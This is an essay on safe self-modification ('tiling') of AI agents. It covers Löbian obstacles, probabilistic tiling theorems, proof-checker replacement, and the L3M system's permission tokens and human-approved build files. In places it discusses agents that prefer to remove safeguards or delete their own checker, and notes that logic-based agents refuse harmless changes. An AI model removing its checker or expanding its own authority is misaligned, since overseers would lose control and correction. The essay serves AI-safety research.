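An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility doesn't need a proof that its successor is safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The 2018 forum post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives some conditions under which such an agent might tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give basic theorems of this kind, which they describe as sketches.

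In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Their main theorem is that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it unmodified.

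One assumption excludes situations in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, then red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above 2/3, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would gain by changing how it decides.

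The other assumptions are also demanding. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications. The agent's reward must depend on what it does, not on the modification itself. The agent must know its own decision procedure. It must also know how good its future best choice will be, though not necessarily what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they count it among the weaknesses of their proof.

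A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, the theorem still holds, except that the agent may prefer a modification by up to ε. If the agent also learns from experience under certain conditions, its preference for modifying itself, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

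An average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to remove a safeguard in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This happens seven times in the first million rounds, yet the average still tends to zero, as the theorem requires. Seven bad rounds in a million may be acceptable for a recommendation system, but even one would be too many for an agent that could delete its own checker.

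One version of the result also has the agent keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though ever more rarely. In a verifier-gated agent, the checker is meant to block some of those actions. The theorems cover an agent that modifies its own responses but keeps a single set of beliefs. The follow-up leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own beliefs, as any new AI model would.

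Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. In a discussion of his research plans, he argued that it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system, and prove that they persist, than to try to prove a safety condition for every action. The two approaches can be combined, though. Proof-Carrying Contracts has a theorem about the whole system that depends on a proof for each call. Demski's criticism applies better to agents that have to judge their own successors, because the logical approach has made such agents refuse even harmless changes.

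### How mathematicians replace a kernel

No proof kernel proves its own soundness, and mathematicians use them without such a proof. When Lean's developers fix a bug, people read the change, run the test suite, recheck old proofs and compare the results with those of other kernels. If the developers want to change the logic itself, mathematicians have to judge from outside the system whether the new rules make sense.

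Gödel's theorem still limits what this process can prove. Breitner's consistency proof for the con-leche kernel assumes that set theory is consistent. It needs some assumption of this kind because, if con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic proves, an unconditional proof in Lean would amount to Lean proving its own consistency.

The assumption does no harm in practice, because users already believe that set theory is consistent. They want to know whether con-leche's code follows the logic, which is an ordinary question about a program. According to a 2016 document published by Open Philanthropy, an effort to let the HOL proof assistant reason about itself ran into many practical problems, but its participants thought it showed that useful self-reference is possible in practice.

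An agent's designer can copy this approach by asking for less than soundness. To replace a checker, the new code only needs a proof of this statement:

If the new checker accepts p as a proof of A, then p is a valid proof of A in the old logic.

The statement is about how a program handles text and doesn't say that A is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving it. If every new checker must also keep this approval rule, then by induction every later checker accepts only theorems of the original logic. Anyone who trusts the original logic can therefore trust them all. Con-ron, the Rust translation of con-leche, already has a proof of this sort.

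Whether the obstacle matters depends on what the designer wants to replace:

| What changes | What somebody has to establish | Does the Löbian obstacle arise? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model that proposes actions | That the new model is as isolated as the old one | No, because the checker still examines every certificate |
| The checker's code, with the same logic | That the new code accepts only valid proofs | No |
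| The logic, which gets new axioms | That the new axioms are true | Yes, if the old logic has to justify them; people can judge them from outside |
| Who approves future versions, when this passes from people to the agent | That every later version will make sound decisions | Yes, unless a fixed rule limits what the agent may approve |

### Whether a proof for each modification is enough

Researchers argued about these cases in 2013, in the comments on the LessWrong post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who worked on program verification, doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter for real systems. He argued that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method works for all programs, and that an AI could choose modifications that are easy to reason about. He suggested requiring a proof of safety with each proposed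 modification. This would rule out some modifications that are safe but that nobody can prove safe, which he didn't consider a great loss.

Benja Fallenstein replied that this proposal was the starting point of the research. The difficulty arises because the successor will approve its own successor, which will approve another, and not because some safe programs have no proof. The first version can't examine the millionth, which a far more capable predecessor will have designed on principles it doesn't understand. The first version therefore has to argue in general terms that each version builds only safe successors, which requires the soundness condition.

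Each is right about a different kind of change. Suppose a planner wants to replace a slow sorting routine in the agent's software with a faster one. An ordinary proof that both routines give the same output is enough to approve the change, without considering what later versions might do. Fallenstein's argument applies when the successor inherits the power to approve changes to the checker, the logic or the specification.

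Fallenstein also thought that informal reasoning couldn't make an AI confident enough to survive billions of changes to itself. To keep the total risk from a billion changes below 1 percent using the union bound, each change can carry a risk of at most one in a hundred billion, and no human reviewer is that reliable. But a designer needs this confidence only for changes to the parts that enforce the guarantee. If the agent can rewrite its search methods a billion times but never its checker, most of those changes can't break any contract.

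### An agent that extends itself under outside authority

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon (2026) describe a recent system built on this division. The system is a Lean program that runs AI agents and lets them write new tools for themselves. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can turn them into a Lean program, which L3M offers back to it as a tool.

The new tool can't do more than the agent could already do. Each permission, such as access to one folder, is a token that a program must receive before it can perform the operation. The program's type lists the tokens it needs, so a person can check its permissions without reading its code. Lean proofs show that a new agent never gets more authority than its parent had and that no agent can grant authority to itself. If a change to L3M's code breaks a proved property, the new version doesn't compile.

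L3M's agents can gain new abilities without having to prove that their own reasoning is sound. A person grants the first authority, and the agents may not change the Lean kernel that checks the proofs. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that some protections rest on something other than proof. For example, the rules for building the software keep programs from forging tokens, but no theorem rules out forgery.

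### What outside approval costs

People who approve new versions can make mistakes or be slow. If an AI model writes a new checker with a new logic, its human reviewers may understand neither, and a month's delay in approving a fix may leave a known bug in place. An agent that could soundly approve its own successors would avoid these problems, which is the best reason to keep working on tiling. For now, the available theorems cover only restricted statements or idealised agents. Meanwhile, a designer can have people decide only changes to the logic and the specification, and let proofs settle everything else.

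L3M has a rule for the decisions that remain. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build instructions, but only a person can approve it. The approval applies to the exact bytes the person read, and any later edit cancels the approval. A family or shop could approve a new checker in the same way, so that nobody could secretly change it between review and installation.

The new checker could then run alongside the old one for a few weeks, with the Airlock acting only when both accept. If they disagree about a certificate, engineers can find out which is wrong while the old rules still protect the money. A new checker with extra axioms will accept some certificates that the old one rejects, so the actions they certify have to wait until people decide whether the axioms are true.
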